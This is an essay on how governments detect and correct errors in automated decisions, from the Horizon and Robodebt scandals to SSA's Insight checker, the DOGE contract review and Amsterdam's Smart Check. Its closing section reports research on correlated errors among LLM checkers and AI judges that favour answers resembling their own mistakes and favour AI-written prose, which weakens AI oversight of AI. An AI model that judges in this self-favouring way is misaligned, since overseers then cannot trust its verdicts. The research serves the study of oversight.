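Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown (2025), an international law firm. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. A jump this large should have made somebody at the Post Office ask whether the system was at fault, even though a new accounting system might uncover thefts that an old one had missed.

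Subpostmasters reported the problem repeatedly. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer and lost, and in 2007 the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. Many recall that helpline staff told them nobody else had the problem, so they had no reason to ask other subpostmasters about it.

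The law of evidence partly explains this. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, and the courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

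If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it didn't. But the evidence of a malfunction is in error logs and bug reports. In these cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held those records, and the defendant couldn't justify a request for them without already having them.

It is less clear how much harm the presumption did. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist who has followed the cases for years writes that, as far as he knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. The Post Office's secrecy may have mattered more. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. In 2013 the Post Office's barrister, Simon Clarke, had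 warned that a Fujitsu engineer who testified for the prosecution had not told the courts about bugs he knew of.

But the presumption that a computer works properly can influence a judge who doesn't quote it. The presumption and the secrecy also made each other worse. Defence lawyers who expect a court to trust the computer may advise their clients to plead guilty, and a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that the software works has less reason to find out whether it does.

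Unlike in Australia, the software itself was faulty, and Horizon's errors produced the false shortfalls. But people decided to treat a shortfall as evidence of theft, to keep quiet about known bugs and to convict. Error correction failed at the judgement stage because the Post Office both assessed complaints about Horizon and stood to lose if they were right. A High Court judge established in December 2019 that bugs had caused shortfalls, in a case that 555 claimants could afford only by suing together. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in bulk in May 2024, mostly without individual appeals.

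Even then, the correction didn't extend to every similar case. The Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with help from the Post Office. In July, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the department's review of those cases was still delayed. Other people had been convicted on evidence from Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate Capture users, but when the first Capture conviction reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, the Post Office opposed the appeal.

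### Changing the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew it after the minister suggested there might be another way forward, then returned with a new version in March. The Conservative opposition also wanted to remove the presumption (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers' speeches in Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate indicate that the government preferred to change the rules of court. One supporter of reform complained that this would leave the presumption in place, and another, Beeban Kidron, called it a "quick fix".

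The government worries that a broad rule would disrupt ordinary trials. Read literally, section 69 would now cover every text message and email, and prosecutors in fraud and rape cases rely on thousands of them. The ministry therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as a Horizon balance, and excluding material that a device only records, such as a photograph. Kidron drew the opposite conclusion in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, arguing that if computer evidence is going to be everywhere, the law must not exempt it from scrutiny.

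The old rule gave little protection either. An expert witness who commented on the Post Office Scandal article recalls a case in which a store detective vouched for a shop's computer, and Fujitsu's engineers would presumably have vouched for Horizon. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes requiring the prosecution to show that its software is reliable, with closer scrutiny for some kinds of software than for others. This would help most if the defence could also see the bug reports. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, describes a bug in the court service's own IT system that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost, and the cover-up that followed.

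### Does a human reviewer help?

The usual remedy for bad automated decisions is to have a person check them, and people did so in two of these three cases. Dutch officials reviewed the applications the model selected, and judges and juries heard the evidence from Horizon.

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when something happened. These students noticed 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of them.

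Experts are also prone to automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
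|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the software was wrong, even the most experienced group accepted its error or made a different one more than half the time. An office that relies on human review therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch most of the software's errors. It can find out only by testing them on cases whose right answer it knows.

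But people may defer to other people just as much as to algorithms. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 2,854 participants advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human expert. They found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever gave it. This did not happen among the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, which took place soon after the childcare scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

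There is also evidence from real work that reviewers can catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect use a predictive model to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were more likely to overrule the model when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own opinion. A Dutch official who had only a high score, with no reasons for it, was much less able to do so.

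Workload also affects how carefully staff can check automated decisions. At its peak, Robodebt produced about 20,000 letters a week. If checking each one properly took half an hour, the department would have needed about 270 full-time staff to do it. Hiring them would have used up much of the saving that made automation attractive, so a manager under pressure would be tempted to allow only five minutes per case.

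Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, for the reasons these experiments suggest. He also argued that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt software it would otherwise have struggled to justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the output.

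Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that the Allegheny staff did catch errors, so oversight can work if reviewers have independent information and real discretion. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence and the Allegheny case provides some. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, agrees in his work on the EU AI Act that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He suggests that institutions distrust them as they do other people in power, for example by limiting their terms, having them decide in groups and making them give reasons. A more practical objection is that many agencies already use algorithms,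 so if a government dropped the requirement for human review before it had something better, people who received a wrong decision would have even fewer ways to contest it.

Green's criticism fits the Dutch case well, because an official's review made the selection of families look more careful than it was. It applies less to Robodebt, where the tribunal's human reviewers found the error and officials ignored them.

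### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law permits. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A national law that permits automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

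The word "solely" could let an office escape the rule by having someone approve every output without reading it. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that calculating a credit score already counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, it held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how their data led to the result, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

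Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows fully automated decisions in more cases but keeps people's rights to get information about a decision, obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An office that uses such a system must choose people with the training and authority to oversee it. People affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

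Most of these protections in the AI Act are not yet in force, though its bans on a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. The right to an explanation depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so probably no one can use it sooner. As of December 2026, a benefits claimant in the EU therefore has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

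The AI Act would also not cover two of the three scandals. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging and Horizon's accounting. The Dutch model would probably count as AI. The GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI, so it would suit a case like Robodebt better.

Both laws give rights to individuals, and Robodebt victims who used their rights often won. But Australia lacked a way to make the department apply those rulings to everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended publishing more tribunal decisions and setting up a system to bring important ones to departments' attention. The Australian Government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and replaced the tribunal with a new one in October 2024. If first-tier rulings are public, lawyers and journalists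 can count how often a department loses on the same point, even if the department does not.

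## AI that finds a government's own errors

Governments used Robodebt and the Dutch childcare model to look for citizens' mistakes. They can also use software to look for mistakes in their own decisions, laws and spending. Correction then depends less on whether wronged people have the time and money to complain.

The best-documented example is Insight, a program that checks disability decisions at the US Social Security Administration (SSA). *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of AI in American federal agencies, classes it as a system "for correcting adjudicatory errors".

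### Reading a judge's draft

Americans who are refused disability benefits can ask the Social Security Administration (SSA) to reconsider, then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the SSA but decides independently. The SSA's Appeals Council can uphold or change the judge's decision, or remand the case (send it back to a judge). Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, report that between 2008 and 2019 most claimants waited more than a year for an appeal, and nearly 110,000 died before they got a final decision. Catching a flaw in a draft decision can save a claimant from repeating part of that wait.

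Insight came from the office that supports the Appeals Council. Its managers had asked for extra staff to work on data and been turned down, so they made the existing staff more productive and used the time saved. They began by recording the reasons for each remand in a standard form, then charted them to see which errors were common in which places. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent, probably because judges and writers had developed shortcuts that usually worked. The office was already removing causes of error before it had an AI checker, by changing its training and making hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance.

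Insight extracts the findings from the text of a decision, adds facts from the case system, and runs about 30 checks, some using fixed rules and others using machine-learning models. For example, if a decision cites a regulation that depends on age, Insight can check it against the claimant's date of birth. It also looks for contradictions, such as a finding that someone can't stand for long followed by a conclusion that they could do a job on their feet. This works partly because every decision must answer the same five questions in the same order, so a program can easily locate the findings.

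Decision writers, who turn a judge's instructions into a draft, run Insight before the decision goes out. Analysts in the appeals office run it on decisions already under review. Insight doesn't propose a remedy, and staff see a reminder in its interface that a flag is only a reason to look further.

### Did Insight reduce errors?

The fullest evaluation is the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the appeals office, where using Insight was voluntary. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and took 4.7 fewer days per case. Their superiors returned 12.6 per cent of their cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5 per cent of other analysts' cases.

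Those superiors used Insight only about a quarter of the time, so they were mostly not just agreeing with the same program. But the analysts who chose to use it may already have been more careful. A separate study of two of Insight's flags found that their precision was above 86 per cent. Neither study measured what share of errors Insight missed, and one employee described finding legal errors in a decision where Insight had found none.

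The inspector general also surveyed staff, and 274 of those who replied had used Insight. About 80 per cent thought its flags were accurate and 74 per cent found them useful. Their views on speed depended on where they worked.

| Effect on the time a case takes | Appeals office (204 users) | Hearings offices (70 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 37% | 10% |
| No change | 32% | 46% |
| Slower | 7% | 23% |
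| Other answer | 24% | 21% |

One employee explained that Insight gives most of its feedback once a draft is complete, so fixing a problem means rewriting. Flags help appeals analysts find errors, which is already their job, but they give decision writers more work. This extra work may save a judge and a claimant a second hearing, but that saving doesn't show up in the writer's own figures.

The SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight by then, and hoped that using it on drafts would reduce remands. The inspector general couldn't tell whether it had, because the hearings offices counted how often staff ran the program and what it flagged, but didn't compare decisions written with and without it. The SSA replied that Insight couldn't guarantee a reduction because many things affect remands, but that is why a comparison was needed. The SSA had introduced Insight at five sites before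 the rest of the country, and could have compared their later remand rates with those of similar offices.

The inspector general also found that the SSA's policy department had never reviewed the flags. If the program misreads a regulation, it will prompt writers in every office to repeat the error, whereas a judge's misreading affects only that judge's cases. The SSA agreed to have the department review the flags.

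Insight was still in use at both levels when the National Academy of Social Insurance published its *Phase One Report* in April 2025. By then the SSA had begun a separate project to flag problems in the reasons given for decisions, with about $2 million from the federal Technology Modernization Fund (*Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*). Glaze and colleagues, two of whom had worked at the SSA, say formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands have been limited.

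Even a thorough evaluation would miss some errors. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) found that in 2023 one judge granted 6 per cent of claims and another granted 95 per cent, while the average was 57 per cent. Two judges in the same office granted 91 and 21 per cent. Their caseloads may have differed, but 12 of the 27 employees interviewed said that judges can read the same evidence differently. The Appeals Council still agreed with most of these judges more than 70 per cent of the time, because it asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge followed the law. Opposite decisions on the same claim could both pass that test. A program that checks a decision for consistency with itself and with policy would have no basis for flagging either.

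### Benefits that people should have received

The SSA's hearings offices first required writers to run Insight only on draft decisions that were fully favourable, meaning they gave claimants everything they asked for. Writers could skip the check for refusals, though the offices planned to require it for those later.

There is a case for checking awards first, because claimants who win have no reason to appeal, and nobody but the SSA will check those decisions. The SSA reviews a random sample of awards before it pays them. Many people who are wrongly refused also never appeal, because they are ill, don't know they can, or assume the judge was right. An agency therefore has to sample unchallenged refusals to learn how often it wrongly refuses people.

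Budgets discourage agencies from looking for people they have underpaid. In its *Limitation on Administrative Expenses* request for 2027, the Social Security Administration (SSA) expects reviews of whether people are still disabled to save about $9 in benefits, net, for each dollar spent. By that measure, a review that finds someone is owed benefits is a loss. The SSA has also said that the data Insight produces could feed fraud detection models, but in the same description it doesn't mention using the data to find people it has underpaid.

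The appeals office once tried something closer to a search for missed entitlements. It trained a simple model to estimate which pending claims would succeed and moved those up the queue. It later extended the model to claims that judges had dismissed on procedural grounds but that might otherwise have led to an award. Judges never saw the predictions, so they couldn't be swayed by them. According to Glaze and colleagues, the model flagged about 10 per cent of cases as likely awards, though only 2.5 to 3 per cent usually led to one, so at most about three in ten of its picks were right. That is poor precision, but a wrong pick only moved someone up the queue. In a fraud model, the same precision would mean that about seven in ten people investigated were innocent.

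### Laws that nobody needs

Sometimes officials follow the rules correctly, but the rules themselves are at fault. Researchers at Stanford University's RegLab, which works with governments on data and AI, built a tool called the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to search entire legal codes. It uses an LLM to check whether each provision fits a description, such as "requires an official to write a report", and supplies the definitions and headings needed to understand that provision. A keyword search for "report" would miss a duty to "inform the Board annually" and return hundreds of passages that merely mention a report.

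San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used the tool to search the municipal code for reporting requirements and found more than 500. Staff then asked departments which reports still served a purpose, and in 2025 Chiu proposed removing or changing more than a third of the requirements. One of these required the public works department to report regularly on a type of newspaper rack that the city no longer had.

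The LLM answered a narrow question, and a lawyer could confirm each answer by reading one provision. The people who wrote and read a report were left to judge whether it was still useful, and only the city's elected Board of Supervisors could repeal the reporting duty. The flags also went to an office that drafts legislation, so it could act on them without persuading anyone else to take up the subject.

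A mistake in this kind of search usually does little harm. If the tool misses an obsolete report, staff keep writing it unnecessarily. Removing a useful report is worse, because many reporting duties exist so that outsiders can notice when a department is failing. Departments have an interest in calling such reports a burden, so it would be sensible to ask the people who rely on a report as well as those who produce it.

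### Catching a bad tender in time

Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called ALICE, first developed by the federal comptroller's office, to check public tenders. Each day it collects new notices from the government's purchasing site and looks for warning signs, such as a clause that restricts competition or a bidder the government has barred from contracts. It emails the results to auditors, who decide which tenders to examine. The court can then suspend a purchase or question the agency making it.

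Speed matters more here than in most audits. In Brazil's electronic auctions, bidding can open as little as eight working days after the notice appears. An auditor who finds a rigged specification within that time can have it rewritten. After the contract is signed, the government may have to go to court to get its money back, and the school or clinic that needed the goods has to wait.

ALICE also has the advantage over Insight of sending its flags to an independent body. The office that wrote a faulty tender can't simply ignore an auditor who can stop it. But auditors have limited time, and an alert that nobody opens before the auction has no effect. The value of suspended tenders, which Brazilian officials often quote, therefore doesn't show how well the system works. The useful figures would be the share of alerts that auditors pursue, the share of those they confirm, and how often they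 find serious problems in tenders that ALICE didn't flag.

### American contracts and regulations in 2025

DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, used AI to go through similar material much faster. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published the code and prompts that DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia had written to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. An LLM labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them.

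The program gave the LLM only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages of what can be a very long document. The LLM had to judge whether a contract directly supported patient care, but its instructions didn't explain how the department's hospitals work. It also got basic facts wrong, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes had been made and that nobody should simply run his code and do what it recommended.

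People reviewed the contracts before the department cancelled any, but ProPublica reported that staff who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had only hours to respond and a limit of 255 characters. A reviewer can't correct many errors under those conditions. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, though it couldn't always tell what part the AI had played.

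The review of regulations was more ambitious. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* described a DOGE presentation that proposed using AI to go through about 200,000 federal rules and eliminate half of them by January 2026. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times and wrongly flagged regulations as going beyond their statutes. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

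San Francisco's search shows that AI can do useful work on legal texts, so the use of legal texts doesn't explain what went wrong at DOGE. The city asked whether a provision required a report. DOGE asked whether a hospital needed a contract and whether a statute required a rule, which experts may have to debate. DOGE also set a target of cutting half the rules before anyone knew how many were faulty. Under such a target, a false alarm helps to meet the goal, and staff who catch it make the goal harder to meet.

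The department could easily have tested the contract program by drawing 200 contracts at random, having staff who knew the hospitals judge them without seeing the AI's labels, and comparing their judgments with those labels. The test would have taken a few weeks and would probably have revealed the false values on the first day.

Software can look for conflicts with a political programme as easily as for conflicts with the law. FedScoop reports that a federal agency for children and families disclosed two tools that search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with the president's orders on diversity. Whether those conflicts are errors depends on whether one accepts the orders. Finding more conflicts wouldn't settle that question, though a legislature or court could.

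### Amsterdam stops its own project

Amsterdam's Smart Check examined welfare applicants, so it belongs with the tools that look for citizens' mistakes, but the city corrected the tool itself. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project from documents and data that the city shared.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which welfare applications need further investigation. The city hoped that a model could choose more fairly and reduce the number of people investigated. After the childcare scandal, it was anxious to avoid discrimination. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and limited the model to 15 factors, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. They chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

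In tests, the model was still biased, wrongly flagging people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training cases until the difference had almost gone, and the city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at identifying those who needed investigation.

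Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for welfare, ended the project that November. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for an outside review.

The city had used its own test to find the fault, admitted it and removed the cause before the model became part of ordinary work. Several things made this easier than stopping Robodebt. Caseworkers were still doing the job the old way, so nobody had to build a replacement. The budget didn't yet depend on savings from the model. The city had said in advance what the model was supposed to achieve, which made it hard to present the result as a success. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from early on, and Groot Wassink would have had to defend to them a model that had failed the city's test.

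The city didn't need to know exactly how biased Smart Check was to stop using it, because the model was meant to outperform the caseworkers and had not. The pilot may have been too small to prove much about bias. Only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged, and when developers divide such a group by sex and nationality, a few cases can reverse the result. A stronger objection than the pilot's size is that the city went back to caseworkers whose own choices may be unfair. Dropping Smart Check prevented new errors but didn't correct any errors the caseworkers were already making, though the pilot had shown how to measure them.

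### When claimants use AI

AI can also help people challenge decisions. A chatbot can explain a refusal letter, list the missing evidence and draft an appeal in a few minutes. The possible gain is large where few people appeal. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that people insured through the government's marketplaces appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44 per cent of the refusals they did appeal. The refusals nobody appealed were probably sounder on average, but if even one in ten was wrong, appeals were correcting only a small part of the errors.

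The quality of this help varies. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a damages claim that cited 45 cases, 18 of which didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. An invented case can cause a good appeal to fail, and someone at the court has to spend time finding out that it is invented.

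More appeals also mean a longer queue unless tribunals can hear more of them. The SSA expects 495,000 requests for hearings in the 2026 budget year, up from 414,000 the year before. It expects to complete 425,000, so about 70,000 more people would be waiting at the end of the year than at the start. If AI help led 10 per cent more people to ask for a hearing, that would add nearly 50,000 cases, which would take about six weeks to complete at the expected pace.

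The SSA plans to catch up by increasing the number of hearings completed per year of staff time by 46 per cent between 2025 and 2027. It is also developing AI that drafts the written reasons for disability decisions. This could save writers a lot of time, but it may make errors harder to spot. Insight and human reviewers often detect a bad decision because its parts are inconsistent. An LLM can write a fluent, consistent explanation for a conclusion that the medical evidence doesn't support. To find the error, the reviewer then has to check the medical file, which may run to more than 1,000 pages.

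A safer way to save time is to handle similar appeals together. The SSA's appeals office tried this, using an algorithm to sort pending cases into small batches with similar features. It hoped staff would spend less time looking up the same rules, and the experiment appeared to reduce processing time and rework. Batches could also make a shared cause of errors, such as a faulty formula, easier to notice.

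### Making someone reply

The inspector general's findings are harder for the SSA to ignore than Insight's flags. The agency can refuse an audit recommendation, but by law it has to report to Congress each year on any that have been open for more than a year. Its *Status of Open Government Accountability Office and Office of the Inspector General* recommendations gives a timetable for each one or a reason for refusing it. The inspector general also publishes a list of recommendations that the agency hasn't carried out.

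Analysts do not have to explain why they dismiss a flag from Insight. Users can send comments to the developers, but only 97 of the 274 in the 2018 survey had ever done so. If staff had to give a one-line reason for rejecting a serious flag, the SSA could calculate the precision of each check from the reasons they record during their normal work. It could also see which flags staff reject without reading, since they would enter the same reason for those within seconds. The rule would have to cover only a few important checks, because otherwise staff would spend too much time writing reasons.

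Requiring writers to justify every flag they reject carries some risk, because they may find it easier to change a sound decision until the flag disappears. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a related problem with another SSA program, which examiners must use when they first decide a claim and which leads them through a fixed series of screens. If the software closes off a line of analysis, nothing about it appears in the record, so a court reviewing the case has no reason to ask why that analysis is missing. Staff therefore need a way to record their disagreement with the software, and that record should reach the claimant and the court.

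Outsiders can't check any of this without figures. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* page publicly lists the agency's AI systems, but the agency doesn't release Insight's data, for privacy or security reasons. It could, without identifying claimants, publish how many flags staff received for each check, how many they accepted, and how many of the decisions were awards and how many were refusals.

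## Whether AI checkers share the same blind spots

Institutions usually check things more than once because they assume a second checker will catch some of what the first missed. The second check adds less when both checkers fail on the same cases.

Suppose that two checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. A correlation measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses a share *q* of errors and the correlation is *ρ*, then:

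share that both miss = *q*² + *ρ* × *q*(1 − *q*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5 per cent.

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Errors found by at least one | Share of the first checker's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 85.75% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

Two good checkers agree most of the time because both are usually right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy will agree on at least 81 per cent of cases.

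Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, such as scoring every paper too generously, and a single checker can have it. Two checkers with the same bias will often make the same mistakes, but unbiased checkers can too. For example, if two LLMs read a paper through the same faulty PDF converter, both may flag the same correct formula as an error.

### How often LLMs make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

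Models from the same company had more mistakes in common. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A newsroom that bought both as checkers would have gained little from the second.

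Those figures show how similar two models' mistakes are when both are wrong. A checker's usefulness also depends on how often it is wrong on the same cases as the model it checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this kind of overlap by having nine LLMs classify 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

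A standard formula converts the correlation of 0.39 among the nine judges into an equivalent number of independent votes. It divides the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation the result cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Some of the overlap arises because certain questions are hard for every model. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared models on nearly 28,000 items. The typical pair agreed far more than chance would predict, but after adjusting for each item's difficulty, the typical correlation was about zero. In a newer panel of ten models, a small dependence remained between models from different companies. Such adjustments estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that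 confuses every LLM but no human would count as hard.

An error that every AI checker misses stays in print whatever the reason, but the reason affects what an editor should buy. If the missed errors are simply hard to find, a stronger model may catch them, while an equally strong one from another supplier probably won't.

When every model gets a question wrong, the error may be in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Perhaps the models shared a misconception, but someone should also check the answer key.

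### AI judges and their preferences

An LLM that marks another model's answers without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that this led AI judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves.

Goel and colleagues had nine LLMs judge 39 models' answers to questions with known solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent. These are old models, and the effect was weaker in the larger judges.

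Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Better models can still leave fewer errors uncaught. If two checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, 15.3 per cent of errors get past both. If better models each miss only 10 per cent but the correlation doubles to 0.6, 6.4 per cent get past both. An institution that assumed the better models' misses were independent would expect only 1 per cent.

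AI judges may also favour AI prose. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLMs choosing between products, academic papers or films preferred options described by an LLM more strongly than people did. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers at ICLR agreed with one another too much, both about the same paper and across different papers. Having an LLM rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

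Using another company's model as the judge, as King and Worthington did, therefore isn't enough to rule out a shared preference, so they needed their other controls.

### Nine adjudicators and one rejected paper

In one experiment in Mueller's December 2026 study of AI review panels, nine LLMs read a paper's reviews and decided whether to accept it, as an area chair would. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a paper that a conference had rejected. All nine LLMs recommended accepting it when they read reviews by other LLMs, but a majority recommended rejecting it when they read the original human reviews.

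The nine adjudicators unanimously disagreed with the conference on 11.2 per cent of all the submissions tested this way when they had AI reviews, and on 5.8 per cent when they had human reviews. If each had tossed a coin, all nine would have disagreed with the conference only 0.2 per cent of the time. Nine adjudicators who read the same reviews are far from nine independent checks, because all of them are likely to miss a flaw that no review mentions.

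The comparison with human reviews is somewhat unfair to AI. The conference based its decisions on those reviews, so an adjudicator who read them could better guess the outcome. The conference may also have been wrong about some papers, since the two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions often disagreed. Some of the papers on which all nine LLMs disagreed with the conference probably deserved to be accepted.

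Mueller has stronger evidence about the reviewers themselves. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and a panel of eight LLMs scored papers only about as well as 2.4 to 3 people. That could still help an editor, since many journals struggle to find three reviewers, but a unanimous panel doesn't amount to eight independent opinions. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

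### Why pooling still helps

Litvak's test suggests that AI checkers don't all share the same blind spots. The best of the 11 configurations caught 71 planted errors, while all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the gain came from using different models.

The systems' misses were far from independent. If they had been independent, the chance of all 11 systems missing a given error would have been the product of their miss rates, about 1 in 6,500, and the expected number of errors missed by all would have been close to zero. Instead, every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. The other systems caught 22 errors that the best one missed, but they had the same difficulty noticing what a paper had left out.

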